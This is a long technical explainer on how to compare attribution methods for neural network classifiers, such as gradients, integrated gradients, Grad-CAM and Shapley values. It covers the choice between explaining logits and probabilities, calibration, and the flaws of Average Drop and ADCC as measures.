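# How to compare attribution methods for neural networks when the predictions are correct

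## What is being compared when several methods explain the same correct prediction?

An attribution method assigns each feature of an input a number for its importance to one output of a trained neural network. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The numbers for one input form an attribution map. For images, the map is usually shown as a heat map over the picture, and many papers call it a saliency map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network, such as reliance on the background of a photograph, and people who have to act on a network's output may want a map as a rationale.

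Researchers have published dozens of attribution methods, and two of them often give noticeably different maps for the same prediction. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example in which VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, correctly labels a photograph of ramen "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. The simplest method, the input gradient, produces a map that resembles the afterimage of a bright light. Averaging such gradients over noisy copies of the photograph marks some ingredients, including the eggs and meat, and an area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Molnar concludes that nobody knows which of these the network used.

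### One network, one prediction

Attribution methods are post hoc, meaning that they run on a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The network alone classified the soup, though people sometimes speak as if the attribution method had recognised it.

A classifier maps an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network the last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit, written S_c for class c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

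P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the probability that the network gives to a class is its confidence in that class. The network makes its prediction before any attribution method is applied, so ten methods applied to the ramen photograph share the same logits and the same label, whether or not the label is right. On a test set of a thousand photographs, accuracy is also the same for every method because it is the network's own, so it cannot be used to rank them. Some methods run the network again on altered copies of the input, but they use those outputs to compute the attribution map, and the original prediction does not change.

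This argument assumes that the methods explain the same network and the same output, and either assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works only on networks with a particular final layer, so applying it to VGG-16 means rebuilding and retraining the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, report that the original VGG-16 gave the wrong top label for 30.38% of validation images and the rebuilt one for 33.40%. A CAM map from the rebuilt network and a Grad-CAM map from the original therefore belong to two classifiers that must disagree on some images. (Several networks that are all correct raise a further problem of their own.)

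An attribution map can explain either the logit or the probability of a class. If one method's map explains the logit and another's explains the probability, the comparison is between two targets as well as two methods. In a two-class problem, logits of 4 and 2 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 2 and 0. A feature can raise the probability of "soup bowl" just by lowering the logit of "plate". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason, and Grad-CAM also starts from the logit.

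### How the main families compute a map

The input gradient is the oldest approach and requires the least computation. If the logit S_c were a linear function of the pixels, w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image I₀. The weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c with respect to the pixels at I₀, and one backward pass computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, the largest of the three channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes around I₀, so it can be close to zero even for a feature that the score depends on heavily.

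Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the rise is over by x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line to the input x from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image:

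IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so the choice of baseline x′ determines which difference the map divides among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) as an example. Integrated gradients gives different results from two baselines, and both are correct. From (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. From (1, 0), x2 gets everything, because only x2 has changed.

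Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms. Others later found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved four uniqueness results, each within a class of attribution methods, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. These results are a reason to prefer integrated gradients if one accepts the axioms and the class, but they are not evidence about how well it explains the prediction for any particular image.

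Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. A convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ in (usually) the last convolutional layer. It averages those gradients over the cells of each feature map to get one weight αₖ, and forms the heat map

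L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The ReLU sets to zero the locations that count against the class. For VGG the grid is 14 by 14, so the map stays coarse even after it is enlarged to the size of the image. CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM, because the weights αₖ match CAM's on networks with the final layer that CAM requires. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient map. Grad-CAM++ weights individual cells of a feature map differently. Score-CAM uses no gradients and instead weights each feature map by the score the network gives when that map is used to mask the image.

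Masking means removing features by replacing them with another value, such as black, blur or the data average. Masking methods don't need access to the network's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them in one notation and finds that each is defined by three choices: how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to condense the results into one number per feature. In this section, D is the set of all d features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S remain.

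Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time. The attribution for part i is the resulting fall, v(D) − v(D without i), and the method needs one run of the network per part. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

RISE removes many parts at once and at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw small grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to avoid sharp edges, shift them by a random amount and multiply the image by each. A pixel's importance is the average class probability over the masks that keep it, or E[v(S) | i ∈ S]. LIME also draws random masks, usually over patches of similar pixels, but then fits a linear model to the outcomes. It picks coefficients b that minimise

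Σ_S π(S) · (b₀ + Σ_{i∈S} bᵢ − v(S))²

plus, as a rule, a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. The coefficients are the attributions. The function π says how much each mask counts, and the user may choose it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Features arrive one by one in random order, each gets credit for the change in output on its arrival, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

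φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ D without i} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A feature's Shapley value is a sum with one term for every subset of the other features. An image has too many subsets to compute them all, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample them. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output with all features present and its output with all features removed.

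These methods also differ in what they put in place of a missing feature. Occlusion and RISE use zeros, LIME uses a default such as grey for images, and KernelSHAP averages over values from the data. Blurring does not always remove a feature fully, since, as Covert and colleagues point out, a blurred mountain is still visibly a mountain.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three inputs and the logit

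s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3

at the input x = (1, 1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0, 0). The score is 1.1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The first two features are redundant: either of them alone lifts the first term to its ceiling of 1. That term is the same as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), a two-input network with which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, showed how gradients and single-feature changes both miss features whose effect has saturated. The third feature has a small effect that never saturates.

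The input gradient gives attributions of (0, 0, 0.1) at (1, 1, 1). The sum x1 + x2 is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in x1 or x2 does not affect the score. A small change in x3 changes the score by a tenth as much.

With *single-feature occlusion*, setting x1 to zero gives min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.1 = 1.1, so the score does not fall. The same holds for x2. Setting x3 to zero gives 1.0, a fall of 0.1, so the attributions are again (0, 0, 0.1).

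Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, where all three features equal α and the first term is min(1, 2α). The gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. The gradient with respect to x3 is 0.1 along the whole line. The attributions are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which add up to 1.1 as completeness requires. The gradient does not exist at the corner, α = 0.5, but this single point adds nothing to the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show more generally that for networks with ReLU and max functions, the method gives the same attributions as for versions with the corners smoothed off.

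Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. Whichever of x1 and x2 is added first raises the score by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. The third feature always adds 0.1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

The agreement within each pair is partly luck. Lower x2 to 0.5 and the score is still 1.1, but now all four methods part ways:

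| Method | At (1, 1, 1) | At (1, 0.5, 1) | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | Rate of change of the score for a small change in one feature |
| Single-feature occlusion | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0.5, 0, 0.1) | Fall in the score when one feature goes to zero and the others stay |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.1) | Share of the rise from the baseline as all features grow in proportion |
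| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.1) | Average rise on a feature's arrival, over all orders of arrival |

Every entry is a true statement about the same function at the same input. Errors arise when someone reads one row as if it were another. A reader of the gradient might conclude that x3 is the most important feature at (1, 1, 1), yet zeroing x3 lowers the output by only 0.1, while zeroing x1 and x2 together lowers it by 1. A reader of the Shapley values might conclude that zeroing x1 alone would lower the output by 0.5, when it would not change the output at all. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit and Shapley values split it evenly. They conceded that preferring one result was "somewhat subjective", which seems right as long as nobody has specified what the map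 is for.

LIME and RISE, the other two masking methods, can also be worked out for this model. If LIME weights all eight masks equally and applies no penalty, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). If it uses only the full input and the three masks that remove a single feature, it gives (0, 0, 0.1), exactly like occlusion. LIME can therefore produce either answer, depending on a setting that many users never change. RISE, keeping each feature with probability one half, gives (1.05, 1.05, 0.85). The ranking is sensible, but most of the 0.85 for x3 comes from x1 and x2 in masks that also keep x3. Covert and colleagues trace this to RISE leaving out the masks that remove the feature being scored. Subtracting the average score over those masks gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) again. Grad-CAM does not apply here because the model has no convolutional layer, but its weights are also gradients, and they vanish in the same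 way if the part of the network above the feature maps has saturated.

Feature visualisation often appears alongside attribution and is easy to confuse with it, but it does not explain a single prediction, so it does not belong in this comparison. It produces an input that strongly activates some unit of the network. For a class, Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image and search for the image I that maximises S_c(I) − λ‖I‖². The result shows what the network responds to in general, and they note that it is not specific to any particular image. In the three-feature model with λ = 0.1, the search ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) whether the input of interest is (1, 1, 1) or anything else, and the equal values do not mean that the three features matter equally.

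### Faithfulness and plausibility

People usually judge a heat map by whether it marks the pixels that ought to matter, and rarely check it against a calculation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does to reach its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

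The three-feature model shows how much a map's appearance can differ from its accuracy. Suppose x1 and x2 are two stretches of road in a photograph of a car, and x3 is the car. The gradient map (0, 0, 0.1) puts all its weight on the car and looks excellent. The map (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) puts ten elevenths of its weight on the road and looks broken. But 1.0 of the network's output of 1.1 does come from the road, and the network still labels the photograph correctly. Now let x1 and x2 be the two halves of the car and x3 a patch of road. The second map now looks good, although the numbers are the same. If the first version had no 0.1·x3 term, the car would not affect the output, and all four methods in the table would correctly give it zero.

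Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about real classifiers. A test that compares the attribution map with a box drawn around the car penalises a method for correctly finding that the network relied on the road. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Human labels for the "right" pixels or words have the same defect, since they record what a model should use rather than what it does use.

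Their argument leaves plausibility some value but limits what an implausible map can establish. Molnar's chapter also has a photograph of a dog beside a book, which VGG-16 labels "greyhound", and the Grad-CAM map marks only the area of the book. The network may have taken its evidence from that area, or Grad-CAM may have gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues say the main obstacle to testing attribution methods is that it is hard to separate a model's misbehaviour from that of the method explaining it. A correct label does not help separate them, since a network can be right for a poor reason.

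Plausible maps are more dangerous than implausible ones because nobody investigates them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that mark content words and would make better decisions, even though every map misstated what the classifier had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

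They also warn against treating faithfulness as something that a method simply has or lacks. Any map reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so it loses information. All four methods also give (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) for the linear model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x3, in which removing x1 really would lower the output by 0.5. The same methods give (0, 0, 0.1) for 1 + 0.1·x3, which ignores x1 and x2. Neither map alone shows that x1 and x2 are substitutes in the original model. Someone who has both maps and knows how each was computed can rule out both simpler models.

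## Can the network's confidence in its prediction show which explanation is better?

The network's confidence on the original input cannot show which explanation is better, because that confidence, like the predicted label, is the same for every post hoc method. Confidence can differ between methods only when a test uses their maps to change the input, for example by masking the pixels that each map ranks low, and such tests have their own problems.

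The network's confidence does not measure how good its grounds for a prediction are, so 99% confidence is no more reason to believe a map than 50% confidence.

### What confidence measures

Confidence looks like the chance that the label is right. Training pushes it in that direction, but the two can differ, and calibration is the agreement between them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

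Pr(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p

Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should then be correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and takes the weighted average of the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. The training loss, −log P for the correct class, seems to be part of the cause. Even after a network labels nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower this loss by raising the network's confidence.

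Newer networks are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found the three most recent designs underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right more often than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% of images against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers. A confidence of 0.8 can therefore mean different chances of being right, depending on the network and the kind of image.

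The standard repair, temperature scaling, shows how loosely confidence is tied to the features a network relies on. It divides all logits by one number T, chosen on held-out data. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, this leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so the predicted label stays the same. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. (The repair did not always survive a change of images: on heavily corrupted photographs it made another network's calibration worse, which is a warning for tests that mask images.)

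If two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98 at temperature T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. Raising T from 1 to 2 halves the gradient of the scaled logit at every pixel, so the heat map looks the same after the usual rescaling for display. A network that recognises cars by the road does so at either confidence. Such a network can even be perfectly calibrated, because calibration depends on how often the predicted labels are right, not on why they are right.

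### Why probability is a poor scale for differences

Many attribution methods and quality measures use changes in the output, so the scale of the output matters too. If there are again two classes and the other class's logit is fixed at 0, the confidence is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−S)), where S is the logit of the predicted class.

| Change in logit | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall in confidence |
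|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | 0.99995 | 0.99753 | 0.002 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.98201 | 0.50000 | 0.482 |

The logit falls by 4 in both rows, which divides the odds P / (1 − P) by exp(4), about 55. Yet confidence falls about 200 times as much in the second row. The slope of P with respect to S is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at S = 0 but only about 0.00005 at S = 10. This flattening of P near 0 and 1 is called saturation.

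Saturation can make methods disagree when they would otherwise agree. Suppose the logit is S = 5·x1 + 5·x2, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). For the logit, the input gradient, single-feature occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (5, 5). For the probability, occlusion gives each feature only 0.007, because either feature alone keeps the confidence at 0.993. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature 0.25, and the input gradient gives each 0.0002. The methods disagree because the softmax adds a ceiling that the logit does not have, much like the one in min(1, x1 + x2).

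Probability is still the right scale for some purposes. For example, if a clinic passes a case to a doctor whenever the network's confidence drops below 0.9, staff may well want to know which features keep it above 0.9.

### The argument for explaining probabilities

Saturation might suggest that methods should always explain logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for probabilities as the general choice. Their main reason is that the softmax ignores anything all the logits share. If the same term t is added to every logit, exp(t) cancels:

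exp(S_c + t) / Σ_j exp(S_j + t) = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j) = P_c

The term t can depend on the input. The probabilities and their gradients stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of t. For example, if the two logits are 2·x1 and 0, adding 10·x2 to both changes the gradient of the first logit from (2, 0) to (2, 10). A gradient map for that logit then puts most of its weight on x2, which has no effect on any probability.

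Training does not determine t, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already observed that a shared term can change logit gradients arbitrarily while the loss stays the same. Lerma and Lucas add an argument from the loss itself. For an image with the correct label c, the loss is L = −log P_c, so

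∂L/∂x = −(1 / P_c) · ∂P_c/∂x

The gradient of one probability captures a feature's whole local effect on the loss. To calculate that effect from logits, you need the gradients of all of them.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the algebra by altering a trained VGG19 network. The altered network sums the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplies the sum by 10 and adds the result to every logit. It gives the same probabilities as the original for every image, but the Grad-CAM maps for its logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps for its probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, since the loss sends no gradient through it.

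The demonstration uses a handful of images and a term built to mislead, so it proves that logit maps can fail this way but not how often they do. Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training might produce such a term by accident, but they do not measure whether it has. Grad-CAM correctly showed that the logit depended on the corner of the image, but that dependence had no bearing on the classification.

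### The argument for explaining logits

The practical problem with using probabilities is that they saturate. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classifies with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM marks the animal when it explains the logit but not when it explains the probability, because the probability's gradients are almost zero.

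Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits for this reason. Integrated gradients is less affected, since its path from the baseline usually passes through inputs where the probability is still changing. Lerma and Lucas suggest log P_c as a third option, but it does not solve Grad-CAM's problem. Its gradient is the gradient of P_c divided by P_c. Since P_c is a single number for any one image, the map keeps the same shape and still fades as P_c approaches 1.

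The other reason, which led Simonyan and colleagues to use logits, is that a feature can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the logit of a rival. Anyone who wants only the evidence for the class will prefer its logit. But a single logit has no fixed meaning, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Part of a feature's apparent evidence for one class may be an equal increase in the logits of all classes.

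In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) showed a network a photograph of a black-footed albatross. It gave a probability of 73% to northern fulmar, a similar bird, and 22% to albatross. The top prediction was wrong, but the same can happen with a correct one. Grad-CAM's logit maps for both classes marked the bird. When Wang and Wang blurred the pixels with negative values on the albatross logit map, the probability of albatross should have risen, but it fell to 1%. When they used the probability map instead, the probability of albatross rose to 84%. From this and larger experiments, they conclude that logit maps locate objects better and probability maps show the contrast between classes better, so the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

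### How probability maps and logit maps are related

The two kinds of map are closely connected. Let E_k be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class k, before the final ReLU. A theorem by Cai gives the corresponding map for the probability of class c:

E_c(probability) = P_c · Σ_{k≠c} P_k · (E_c − E_k)

The proof starts from the chain rule. The gradient of P_c is P_c(1 − P_c) times the gradient of S_c, minus P_c·P_k times the gradient of S_k for every rival k. Since 1 − P_c is the sum of the rivals' probabilities, the terms pair off into differences. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients and multiplies them by the feature maps. Both operations are linear, so the result for gradients carries over to maps. (Some middle lines of the published proof have the signs reversed, but the final formula is correct.)

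Suppose a network gives three species of bird the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At the bird's body, all three logit maps have the value 5. At the beak, they have the values 2, 0 and 1. The logit map for the first species marks the body more strongly than the beak. Its probability map is 0.7 · (0.2·2 + 0.1·1) = 0.35 at the beak but zero at the body, because the body counts equally towards all three species. A shared term t also disappears from the probability map, because it adds the same amount to every E_k.

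Wang and Wang had proved an equivalent result three years earlier, in a form that is easier to interpret. Up to an overall factor, the probability map is

E_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k · E_k, with α_k = P_k / (1 − P_c)

so each rival's map counts in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. The overall factor is P_c(1 − P_c), the slope from before, which explains why the map fades at high confidence. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the map would undo the fading. In the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, however, 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to exactly 1, and the axolotl's own term is lost.

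The log-odds of the class, log(P_c / (1 − P_c)), keep the contrast without the fading, because shared terms cancel and the score does not flatten at high confidence. The expression above is also the Grad-CAM map for this score, which can be computed directly from the logits as S_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(S_k). The score still mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes, so it is no use to someone who wants only the evidence for the class.

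The weights α_k also depend on calibration. If two rival classes have logits of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. With three or more classes, recalibrating a network can therefore change the shape of its probability maps without changing the shape of its logit maps or any of its predicted labels.

### Comparing methods on the same score

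The choice of which score to explain can matter more than the choice of attribution method. Cai tested ResNet-18 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured Average Drop, the mean percentage fall in confidence when the network is given only the parts of the image that the map keeps. Lower is better. Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 30.20 when it explained the logit, 32.55 when it explained the probability, and 18.73 when it explained a combined score, S_c + log P_c. Five methods that all explained the combined score, including Grad-CAM, differed by only about one point, from 18.71 to 19.86.

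I would expect a smaller gap from the formulas, which imply that the combined map approaches the logit map as confidence nears 1.

The combined maps also kept more of each image, which by itself tends to lower Average Drop, so the size of the gap needs replication.

The design of a test can also favour one score. Wang and Wang changed each pixel of ImageNet photographs very slightly, in the direction given by a gradient, and tested nine networks. Gradients of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy, while gradients of the logit mainly raised the logit. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found the same pattern in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, after Wang and Wang told them that the limit on the pixel changes had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. Each kind of map did best on the score it explained, so probability maps will tend to do better on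 a test that measures changes in probability, even if the logit maps describe the logit just as accurately.

Default settings make this mismatch easy to miss. RISE averages class probabilities, whereas Grad-CAM starts from the logit. Wang and Wang also found that, although the inventors of integrated gradients meant it for probabilities, popular software often applies it to logits because PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that results depend on whether a method explains the logit or the probability.

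Anyone comparing methods should therefore choose one score in advance, state it, and check that the code passes it to every method. The quality measure should use the same score where its definition allows. For a question about two classes, such as why the network chose "soup bowl" over "plate", the difference between their logits is a good candidate because it does not saturate and any term shared by both logits cancels.

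## Is the change in confidence after masking a valid measure?

The change in confidence after masking is not a valid measure of an explanation by itself. A map that keeps almost the whole image barely changes the confidence, so it gets an excellent score without explaining anything. The more useful fixes compare maps that keep or remove the same amount of the input. Even then, a network's confidence on masked inputs is often badly calibrated.

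### Average Drop and Average Increase

The two usual measures come from Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*. To compute them, one rescales the attribution map to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each pixel of the image by its value on the map. The important pixels stay bright and the rest go dark. Let Y_i be the network's confidence in a class for image i, and O_i its confidence in the same class for the masked version. Over N images,

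Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

Average Increase = (100 / N) · Σ_i [O_i > Y_i]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the confidence rose and 0 otherwise. A low Average Drop and a high Average Increase count as good. The reasoning is that a network should stay confident if it still sees what it relied on, and may become more confident without a distracting background. On ImageNet, Chattopadhay and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 36.84 for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 for Grad-CAM. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), recent papers on class activation maps still use both measures frequently.

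Average Drop ignores rises in confidence, and Average Increase ignores their size. Suppose the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on one image and rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on another. The Average Drop is 25%, because the rise counts as zero when averaged with the 50% fall. The Average Increase is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the rise had been from 0.4 to 0.4001.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Cai's Average Drop for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 was 30.20. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, got 42.90 for the same method and network, also on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The difference of 12.70 presumably comes from implementation details, such as how each map was rescaled. It is more than twice the gap Poppi and colleagues found between Grad-CAM++ (17.85) and Score-CAM (12.81) on that network.

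### Keeping the important region or removing it

Some papers use the name Average Drop for the opposite test, which removes the important region, so a large drop is good. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) does this, although it cites Chattopadhay and colleagues for the measure. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, also darken the important region and treat a high Average Drop and a low Average Increase as good. They worked with face classifiers, which use the face as a whole and can lose confidence when given only the relevant features. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* keep the region and treat a low drop as good. An Average Drop of 70 is therefore a poor result in some papers and a good one in others. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) avoids the confusion by reporting "Average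 Drop" and "Average Drop in Deletion" in separate columns.

The two tests can give different results for the same map even after the sign is reversed. Suppose a map marks only x1 in the three-feature model from earlier, s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), and we use the score in place of the confidence. Keeping x1 and zeroing the other two features lowers the score from 1.1 to 1.0, a drop of 9%, which is close to ideal. Zeroing only x1 does not lower the score at all, which is the worst possible result. The feature x1 is sufficient for most of the score but not necessary, because x2 can replace it. A paper that reports only one of the tests therefore measures only sufficiency or only necessity.

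A useless map that gives every pixel the value 1 can score well on both tests, because keeping the marked region leaves the image intact and removing it leaves a black image.

### A map that explains nothing and scores best

Poppi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a map they call Fake-CAM, which is the same for every image and prediction. It is 1 everywhere except in one corner pixel, where it is 0. They compared it with real methods on the whole ImageNet validation set. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15, against 26.13 for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 66.42 for Grad-CAM. Its Average Increase was 45.51, against 24.75 for Score-CAM.

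They state that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both measures for all six networks they tested. Their own table supports this for Average Drop, where Fake-CAM never exceeds 0.38 and no real method gets below 5.37. It does not support it for Average Increase:

| Network | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.51 | 24.75 | 20.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 45.37 | 40.41 | 34.46 |
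| ResNet-50 | 47.54 | 46.00 | 40.63 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.98 | 47.93 | 42.07 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 46.70 | 45.70 | 41.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 42.43 | 47.70 | 42.63 |

Score-CAM has a higher Average Increase than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, and on ResNeXt-101 even Grad-CAM++ is slightly ahead of Fake-CAM. Fake-CAM is still a valid counterexample after this correction, because its map is useless yet has an almost perfect Average Drop, so a low Average Drop does not imply a good explanation. Average Increase is not much more reliable. Blacking out one corner pixel probably raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, which would explain why Fake-CAM's Average Increase stays between 42 and 48. A method that scores 45 has therefore done no better than an arbitrary tiny change to the image.

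Real methods benefit from the same loophole to a smaller degree. On ResNet-50, the average pixel value of the map was 0.22 for Grad-CAM and 0.44 for Grad-CAM++, so Grad-CAM++ showed the network about twice as much of the image. This may explain much of the difference in their Average Drop, which was 32.99 for Grad-CAM and 12.82 for Grad-CAM++. It doesn't explain Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++, because Score-CAM kept slightly less of the image and still had a lower drop (8.61). But Score-CAM computes its weights from scores on masked images, which is nearly what Average Drop tests.

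### Combining Average Drop with other measures

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, that adds two requirements. *Complexity* is the average value of the map over all pixels, and lower is better. *Coherency* is the correlation between the original map and the map that the same method gives for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three parts, written as fractions:

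ADCC = 3 / [1 / Coherency + 1 / (1 − Complexity) + 1 / (1 − Average Drop)]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its terms is close to zero. One term is 1 − Complexity, and Fake-CAM has a Complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is 0.01% even though its Coherency is perfect.

The choice to weight the three parts equally affects the ranking. The table below shows the published averages for ResNet-50, in percent. The last column is recalculated from those averages, with Complexity counted twice.

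| Method | Coherency | Complexity | Average Drop | ADCC | With Complexity counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.80 | 22.24 | 32.99 | 75.27 | 75.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97.84 | 43.99 | 12.82 | 75.86 | 69.7 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 97.47 | 42.25 | 15.21 | 76.19 | 70.6 |
| Score-CAM | 98.12 | 42.05 | 8.61 | 78.14 | 71.9 |

Grad-CAM moves from last place to first. Equal weights make compactness count as much as preserving the confidence, but a compact map is not necessarily faithful. If a network uses most of the image, an accurate map will be large and its ADCC score will be lower. Coherency has a similar defect, because any method that ignores the image and always returns the same map gets a perfect score.

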